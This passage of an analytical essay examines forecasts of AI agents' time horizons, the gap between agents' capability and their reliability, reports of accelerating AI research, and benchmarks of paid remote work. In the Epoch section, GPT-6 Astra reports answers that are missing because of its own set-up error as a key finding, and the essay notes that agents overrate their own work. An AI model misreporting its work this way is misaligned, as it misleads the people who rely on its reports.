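|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 months, March 2027 | 20 months, January 2028 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 tasks) | 12 months, May 2027 | 25 months, June 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 15 months, August 2027 | 30 months, November 2028 |
| 7 months (original trend) | 24 months, May 2028 | 49 months, June 2030 |

The starting value affects the dates less than the doubling time does, especially for distant targets. If the horizon instead starts at the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month around April 2027. The two ends of that model's very wide confidence interval give July 2026 and August 2027. At this pace, a starting value wrong by a factor of three shifts the dates by less than six months. Depending on the doubling time, the dates for a working year span almost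 two and a half years.

None of these dates is a forecast of when AI could do a bookkeeper's job. An agent with a one-month horizon at 50 percent success would still fail at half of month-long tasks, and much of a bookkeeper's month consists of short, separate tasks. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up and solve them in parallel. Similarly, posting an invoice takes minutes, however many invoices there are, so an agent might handle most entries with a horizon of an hour or two. Keeping a year of accounts consistent is closer to a single long task. An agent could be ready to post invoices long before it could keep a year of accounts consistent, and it would not necessarily become ready for either when its horizon passed 167 hours.

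In a January note on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) acknowledged that nobody has properly defined what a three-year horizon would mean. Even measuring how long such a task takes would be hard, because several experts would each have to spend three years on the same project.

### How solid is the trend?

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Elsewhere, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted success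 better on tasks they had left out when fitting it.

The correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same answer, so the re-analysis doesn't undermine the recent values, but it is more of a problem for the extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks longer than METR's current ones to continue the straight line. Horizons could jump without much improvement in the models if difficulty flattens out again between a day and a month, or stall while the models keep getting better if it rises more steeply.

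They do not dispute the exponential growth so far, but others have. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) argued that the trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of a logistic curve, because a new model has to solve only one more task to stay on the line. This overstates the problem, because METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so the method can't by itself make horizons grow at a regular pace. The objection is stronger for recent models, whose horizons depend on a handful of hard tasks. shash42 also pointed out, correctly, that AI companies are trying to improve at this kind of task, so progress on it may be faster than on work they neglect.

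The human times are another possible source of error, because METR treats each of them as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if METR's times are all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift the dates in the table by about four months at the newest doubling time.

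METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, but someone who gives up on a task after five hours would presumably have needed more than five. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would bring the dates forward by one or two months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than METR's figures suggest.

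The past data also give little basis for choosing which curve to extend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four reasonable statistical models that fit METR's January data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's own comparison favored an exponential over a straight line and over a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, but it used only AI models released up to March 2025. An exponential remains a sensible default for the next few doublings, but extending it for seven is doubtful.

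### From software tasks to whole jobs

People often share METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, a claim that is often implied and sometimes stated outright, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR rejects that inference and gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

METR measures a task's length by the time it takes contractors who start out knowing little about it, much as a new hire or a freelancer would. An experienced employee who knows the project would need less time. For example, a temporary clerk might take a morning to untangle a set of unpaid invoices, while the regular bookkeeper, who remembers the disputes behind them, needs 20 minutes. On METR's scale, this would count as a morning's task. An agent with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does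 in a day.

METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Growing by that factor takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at the newest doubling time. The levels date from mid-2025 and are well out of date, but the lag matters for bookkeepers, who spend their days in accounting software and on banks' websites. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

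In some fields, human time may be the wrong measure. METR doubted that it suited questions about videos, where models could already handle hour-long ones. Nguyen and Fithian cite April 2026 research by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of paid tasks. If that holds for office work in general, an employer can't use a model's time horizon to work out, even roughly, which of a clerk's tasks the model could take over.

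METR's remaining reason is that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For example, a program might confirm that every payment in a ledger matches an invoice but miss something an accountant would notice, such as half the expenses being in the wrong category.

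The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting on the results. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

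Part of the explanation is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. This works well for coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to become clear. In bookkeeping, for example, a program can check whether a bank reconciliation balances, but it can't score the decision to ask the owner about a suspicious restaurant bill.

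Models are improving at judgment too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". The newer models' designs were evidently still not useful, and two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. For now, the steep, well-measured trend covers the work that is easiest to score, and nobody has a comparable trend for other work.

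### Could growth speed up?

There is a simple argument that the horizon must grow faster than exponentially if AI is ever to match people at everything. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon. Doubling at a steady rate always leaves the horizon finite, so the doublings would have to come faster and faster. METR discusses this possibility in its January note but has little data to support it.

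Gradual changes in the doubling time have fairly little effect on when the horizon reaches a working month, but they greatly affect the dates for much longer horizons. If every doubling from 16 hours takes 3.6 months, the horizon reaches a working month after 12 months and a working year after 25. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, those dates move up to 11 and 19 months, and the horizon passes every finite length by 36 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer than the last, the working month arrives after 14 months and the working year after 34.

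The best evidence for acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigation behind many of November's revised forecasts. Anthropic gave METR data on how it trains its models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate compares the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

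Outsiders can check only a little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain about it.

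The public case relies heavily on a chart of Anthropic's models on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz notes that the chart's released models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the chart and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The difference matters for extrapolation because a jump brings every later date forward by the same few months, whereas a faster rate shortens every future doubling.

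Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet that threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

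This finding is a good reason to take the faster rows of the table seriously, but not to add a new row by halving METR's newest doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of the acceleration, and an unreleased model affects METR's public trend only once METR can test it. With a doubling time of 1.8 months, the illustrative horizon would have grown from 16 hours to a working month by November 2026, and would reach a working year by June 2027.

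### Could growth slow down?

The acceleration at Anthropic may also run into limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks the doubling in speed refutes the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back, but that a shortage could still slow it later. He also thinks part of the speedup came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from extra research labor. Gains from a new training method can run out, and the next few doublings would then take longer than the last few.

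Even if growth on METR's tasks continues, it may not carry over to paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that the horizons OpenAI and Google measure on their own research work, at 80 percent success, are dozens of times shorter than estimates extrapolated from METR's chart, and that the gap has been growing. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates, as in computer use, but a growing one means that horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than on METR's tasks. Dates calculated from METR's trend therefore become more misleading the further ahead they are.

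## Are agents becoming reliable as fast as they become capable?

Naam's comparison is a recent version of an older complaint, that agents take on harder work without becoming dependable at it. Skeptics call this a reliability plateau. They claim that agents can complete longer and longer tasks half the time, but that the length of task they can complete at the higher success rates employers need is growing slowly or not at all.

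The claim that reliability is improving "slowly or not at all" could mean three things. An agent's horizon at 80 or 99 percent success might stay flat while its 50 percent horizon grows. The high-success horizons might be shorter but double just as often, so the gap stays proportionally the same. Or they might grow more slowly, so the gap widens.

### A constant risk of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t then falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50 percent horizon H₅₀ is the half-life:

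S(t) = 2^(−t/H₅₀)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about a 4 percent chance of failing in each hour of the task. It finishes 71 percent of 8-hour tasks and 25 percent of 32-hour ones. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which it succeeds with probability p:

t = H₅₀ × log₂(1/p)

For 80 percent success, the logarithm is 0.32, so the 16-hour agent's horizon drops to about 5 hours. For 99 percent, the logarithm is 0.0145, so the horizon drops to 14 minutes.

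Ord's model implies a fixed ratio between the horizons at different success rates, since halving the hourly risk doubles them all. Under this model, flat reliability is also hard to reconcile with a rising 50 percent horizon. If that horizon grows from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours, the predicted failure rate on one-hour tasks falls from 26 to 4 percent.

METR's measurements show a larger drop from the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon than Ord's formula predicts. A LessWrong thread by tdko gives GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes, which is 0.18 of its 50 percent horizon, while the formula predicts 0.32. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had an 80 percent horizon of 20 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

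A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have one of nine hours. Across all the tasks, the agent's 50 percent horizon is about 2.5 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The hard tasks cause failures even when they are short, which lowers the 80 percent horizon, while the easy ones keep the overall success rate near half on longer tasks.

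METR's curve can allow for this because METR fits its slope to each AI model's results. The table compares Ord's model with a METR-style curve for an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent. The METR-style curve has the slope implied by GPT-5's two horizons.

| Required success rate | Constant risk of failure | Curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
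| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Being 95 percent confident that an agent's failure rate is below 1 percent would require it to succeed at about 300 independent tasks in a row, more than METR's whole test contained at the start of 2026.

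### Has the gap stayed fixed?

In response to the plateau claim, METR says that horizons at 50 and 80 percent success have followed very similar trends, and it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to do the same. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon is 0.18 times its 50 percent horizon. On this view, that gap amounts to a delay of about two and a half doublings, because an agent's 80 percent horizon reaches a given length once its 50 percent horizon is 5.5 times as long.

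At least one later model doesn't fit this pattern as well. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's. Its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, only two minutes longer than GPT-5's, so the ratio between its two horizons was 0.09. Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5 on long tasks, but not much better on the shorter ones it might have been expected to master.

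The Opus 4.5 result is a single, imprecise estimate, so it doesn't establish a trend. METR reports in its note on the metric's limits that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Opus 4.5. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so a few unexpected successes on long tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80 percent horizon. Still, the ratio of the 80 percent horizon to the 50 percent horizon fell from 0.22 to 0.18 to 0.09 across three leading models, as it would if the gap between capability and reliability were widening.

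Forecasters should have noticed the 80 percent figures early. A comment in the same LessWrong thread pointed out that the 80 percent horizon reaches 4 hours by the end of 2025 on the faster-than-exponential curve published with *AI 2027*. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, about a ninth of that. Its 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours might have made the forecast look on track.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

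OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that coding agents' success rates on tasks set by the company's own researchers had generally risen since January. But in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. An AI classifier read the sessions, judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

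OpenAI announced in the same post that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes human direction, so an agent that finishes a two-day task after three corrections meets it but would not qualify as a drop-in worker.

A November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, looked separately at the work that agents finished alone. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. If the tasks stayed comparable, reliability did not stay flat, since agents became much more likely to finish work of the same length unaided.

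Naam compares in-house figures like these with METR's trend. METR has not measured every new model, so Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into an estimate of the horizon METR would find. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons are 33 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

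The 12-minute figure is plausible. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two October success rates gives an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 2.2 hours. This fit treats each band of task lengths as a single length near its middle.

For Google, Naam relies on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This fits the view that agents can work unsupervised only on short tasks, but it is a judgment about the whole research process rather than task length. OpenAI's figures deserve more weight here because they track the same kind of work over several months.

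### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison is uneven. The long horizons are projections, and 26.7 hours at 80 percent success is well above the 16 hours beyond which METR considered its own measurements unreliable. The ratios of 133 and 177 also compare each company's agents with the best model from any company. The lower ratios of 33 and 41 are a better guide because they match each projection to the model in question.

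The in-house rates have problems too. A task doesn't count as completed alone if a researcher interrupts the agent, even if the agent would have finished it without help. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, success rates will understate the improvement. Because METR times people who are new to a project, the same piece of work can count as two hours on its scale and half an hour on OpenAI's.

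Naam's critics have objected that some requests may be impossible, which would lower the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon. If a tenth of the researchers' requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, that would cut the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2.3 and the 50 percent horizon by a factor of 1.3. If more than a fifth were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent at any task length.

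Part of the gap is real, however, because work for a colleague has to meet a higher standard than passing an automatic test. METR (2025) found that agents' performance dropped when it judged their work as a whole. That finding is based on 18 issues from two large open-source software projects, and the maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to fix each one.

METR's measurements concern a different kind of task, so Naam's ratios do little to refute them. But the ratios do give employers good reason not to assume that a 12-hour horizon means an agent can be left alone for 12 hours' worth of work. OpenAI's researchers still value agents that need supervision. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher, asked hypothetically, would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep them.

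The growth of the gap matters more for forecasts than its size. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The rates in the November post support this finding. Fitting the same curve to the March rates gives a 50 percent horizon of about 51 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50 percent horizon had grown 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every five months, while the 80 percent horizon had grown by less than a third, a rate that would double it in about 19 months.

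That calculation is fragile because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate for the longest tasks had been 33 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16. Impossible requests could also make the gap seem to widen, because they cap the success rate no matter how much agents improve. A widening gap is still the better reading of OpenAI's data, but it is uncertain.

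### Knowing which tasks will fail

A single success rate leaves out much of what people mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering and treats them as separate from raw capability. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety is how severe its failures are. In tests of 14 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

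Of the studies designed to test the plateau claim, this one supports it most strongly. But it covers only models released before February 2026, and it measures consistency, so an agent that gives a wrong answer every time counts as perfectly consistent. METR's 80 percent horizon instead measures how long a task can be before an agent's expected success rate falls below 80 percent.

One common measure of consistency is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If an agent has an independent 90 percent chance of success on each attempt, it has only a 43 percent chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts. An agent that always succeeds at nine-tenths of tasks and always fails at the rest has the same 90 percent average, but it succeeds on all eight attempts for 90 percent of tasks.

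In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5's failures were closer to consistent failure on particular tasks than to random failure across all of them. An employer who knew in advance which tasks it always completes could therefore already have relied on it for some that take two hours. A bookkeeping agent that always mishandles foreign-currency invoices is easier to employ than one that mishandles a random tenth of all invoices, because the owner can give those to somebody else.

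In OpenAI's data from August to mid-October, agents succeeded alone at an estimated 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at 25 percent of requests to write the code that runs and serves models. A firm designed around agents could give them mostly the kinds of work they usually complete alone, but a drop-in worker would have to do whatever the job involves and know when to ask for help.

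### Later dates for dependable agents

In the earlier illustration, a 16-hour horizon in May 2026 doubles every 3.6 months and reaches a working month at 50 percent success around May 2027. If the reliability gap stays fixed, the horizon reaches a working month at 80 percent success in November 2027 on Ord's model, or February 2028 with GPT-5's ratio. At 99 percent, the dates are March 2029 and October 2029, respectively. So if capable agents arrive in 2027, dependable ones for the same kind of task would follow about six months to two and a half years later.

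The AI Futures Project's forecasts already include some of this delay. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is based on the length of task an AI can complete with 80 percent success, so adding the fixed gap to these forecasts would count it twice.

A widening gap causes a longer delay. If the 80 percent horizon starts from GPT-5's ratio but doubles every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it reaches a working month in November 2029, almost two years later than with a fixed gap. The in-house figures give an even wider range. If the 80 percent horizon for OpenAI's agents started at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubled every five months, they would complete day-long tasks unaided 80 percent of the time by late 2028. If it doubled every 19 months, the pace estimated from this year's rates, they would reach that level in 2034.

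For METR's tasks, the best default assumption is still a fixed gap between capability and reliability, because it fits most of the data and the main exception is a single noisy estimate. For work that people actually delegate, the evidence leans toward a widening gap. Forecasts of AI that excels at well-specified software tasks may therefore need to change by less than a year, but forecasts of agents that can do a job unsupervised could be off by several years.

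## How much paid remote work can agents finish on their own?

The best public estimate is that agents can finish about 16 percent of whole paid projects on their own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, tested in mid-2026, did at least as well as the professional who originally did the job on that share of freelance projects. On other tests from the second half of 2026, the leading agents scored between 60 and 82 percent. These results are compatible because the tests cover different work and use different measures of success. A score of 70 percent can mean that an agent finished seven jobs out of ten, or that it met 70 percent of the requirements on every job and finished none.

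### Freelance projects, judged as a client would judge them

The 16 percent figure comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test run jointly by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) hired 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work, paying $41 on average. They collected 550 projects this way, discarded more than half and added some from other sources, for a final set of 240. The set is worth about $144,000 at the professionals' own prices.

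Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The projects cover 3D modeling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications.

The agent receives the brief and the files. Human graders compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so graders now give a single overall verdict. The index's automation rate is the share of projects that graders accept.

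Three graders judge each project, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, puts agreement between graders at 94.4 percent. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because graders agree almost automatically when agents fail nearly every project. Two graders who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree 95 percent of the time.

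| Agent | Acceptance rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 38 |

The last three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Many reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026) in early July, give Fable 5's original figure of 16.1 percent. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the graders could finish. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says the rate would have been 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8 percent. With so few projects, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 12 to 21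 percent.

Neither organization appears to have published a score for a later model, such as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The figure is therefore about five months old and probably too low for the best current agents.

### How much of the rise came from better models?

The top acceptance rate rose more than sixfold in under a year. Part of the rise may come from a more generous test. An agent could spend up to $30 on each project at launch, and by the July update the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose computing costs more. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this loop especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

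The generous set-up is the better guide for an employer who wants to know what agents can do now. But it makes the trend harder to extrapolate, because any gain from adding a critic happens only once. The published results don't include the older models in the generous set-up, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the set-up. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence that the models themselves improved, since both had the critic and the same software, although Fable 5 had three times the budget.

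Scale Labs reported that early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Of the early failures, 46 percent involved poor quality and 36 percent involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too soon. Others involved unusable files or inconsistencies, such as a house that changed design from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. These percentages describe the agents of 2025, but the examples in the July update suggest that quality was still a problem.

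In one of those examples, a client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' but had crude, rounded prongs. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a picture attractive enough that a client who looked only at it might have paid for the work, but its 3D model of the room was untextured and misshapen.

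The bathroom also helps to explain why the index still needs human graders. To catch the false bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the room's shape, and agents were still weak at using that sort of software. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. It tuned the judge on work by earlier models, of which human graders had accepted 3.3 percent, and then tested it on two new models. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the human figure, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

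OpenAI has since reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Later agents may therefore do better on the Remote Labor Index, and AI judges may make fewer mistakes, but nobody has published the comparison that would settle either point.

### Longer projects were not harder

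On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon, which assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, doesn't fit this work. A professional can transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game fairly quickly, but agents could do neither. They took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

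This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply METR's trend to freelance work. The evidence is limited, though, because most models passed so few projects that a moderate effect of project length could be hard to see. Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects, ranging from short jobs to ones of more than 100 hours.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Unlike freelance projects, work inside an organization often comes without a brief that a stranger can follow, so Epoch AI began testing models on its own work. In an early attempt, the models failed all three tasks. In October 2026, Epoch published results for six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. It graded the models by the standards it applies to employees.

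Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Neither finished any task well enough that Epoch would have accepted the work from an employee without revision.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. An experienced researcher would probably have raised the limit and started again. GPT-6 Astra instead reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report could look complete, and a manager would have to examine the experiment's set-up to find out that a main conclusion was wrong.

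Another task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style. Fable 5.1 had the data and many earlier examples to learn from, but it crammed so much information into its chart that readers would have struggled to see the point. Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have agents check each other.

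Two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level of a contractor. Epoch might well pay a contractor for work of that quality, though it expects more from its own staff. So whether an agent's work is acceptable can depend on whose work it replaces.

The zero pass rate partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always be those that models fail. Agents can therefore do some of Epoch's work despite the zero pass rate, though plenty remains that no model can do alone. The test also has few tasks, all from one small organization with unusually demanding readers.

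### Simulated offices and professional exercises

Other researchers test agents in simulated workplaces. The best-known early example is TheAgentCompany, a mock software company from December 2024 with 175 tasks, internal websites and AI models playing the agent's colleagues. The best agent finished 24 percent of the tasks, and scored 34 percent with partial credit for the steps it completed on the rest.

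Scores in simulated offices have risen a long way since then. Fable 5.2 scored 69.6 percent on ORGWorld, which puts an agent through simulated nine-hour workdays. The rise from 24 to almost 70 percent is only a rough guide to two years of progress because the two tests are different. A nine-hour day with interruptions is closer to real employment than a single assignment with a complete brief. But ORGWorld's simulated colleagues follow scripts written in advance, according to *CoworkerBench* (2026), another test of agents among simulated coworkers. The scripts make the test fair and repeatable because every agent meets the same colleagues, but they also remove some of the trouble that real colleagues cause when they forget a request or change their minds.

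OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Industry experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached about 71 percent.

Many people now follow progress on GDPval through Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing their work with each other's. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item from August 2026, gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,861, over 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means graders prefer the higher-rated model's work about 64 percent of the time. An employer can use the ratings to choose between models, but they don't measure how often either model's work is good enough.

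Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers, runs a test called APEX-Agents. Agents use the usual documents, spreadsheets and email to complete tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that would take a person several hours. When Mercor introduced the test in January 2026, the best agent scored 24 percent. By late September, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5 percent on a revised version, plus or minus 4.7 points. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent and Fable 5.1 68.6 percent.

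Mercor's accounting test is closer to a bookkeeper's work. Agents have to work across accounting software, spreadsheets and PDF files. Opus 5.5 led in September with 61.8 percent of the marks, followed by Fable 5.1 with 61 percent.

Agents' Last Exam is broader, with 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize it and GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from the government's list of occupations. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is a sensible way to compare expensive new models, but the broader selection is better for estimating how much paid remote work agents could take over, because most remote employees don't work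 in fields like chip design.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The tests differ in several ways at once, so no single correction turns one score into another.

| Test | Work | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many in design and media | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting tasks | 61.8% | September 2026 |
| ORGWorld | Simulated office days | 69.6% | Late 2026 |
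| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks | 75.5% | September 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | One research group's own tasks | 82% of requirements, no task passed | November 2026 |

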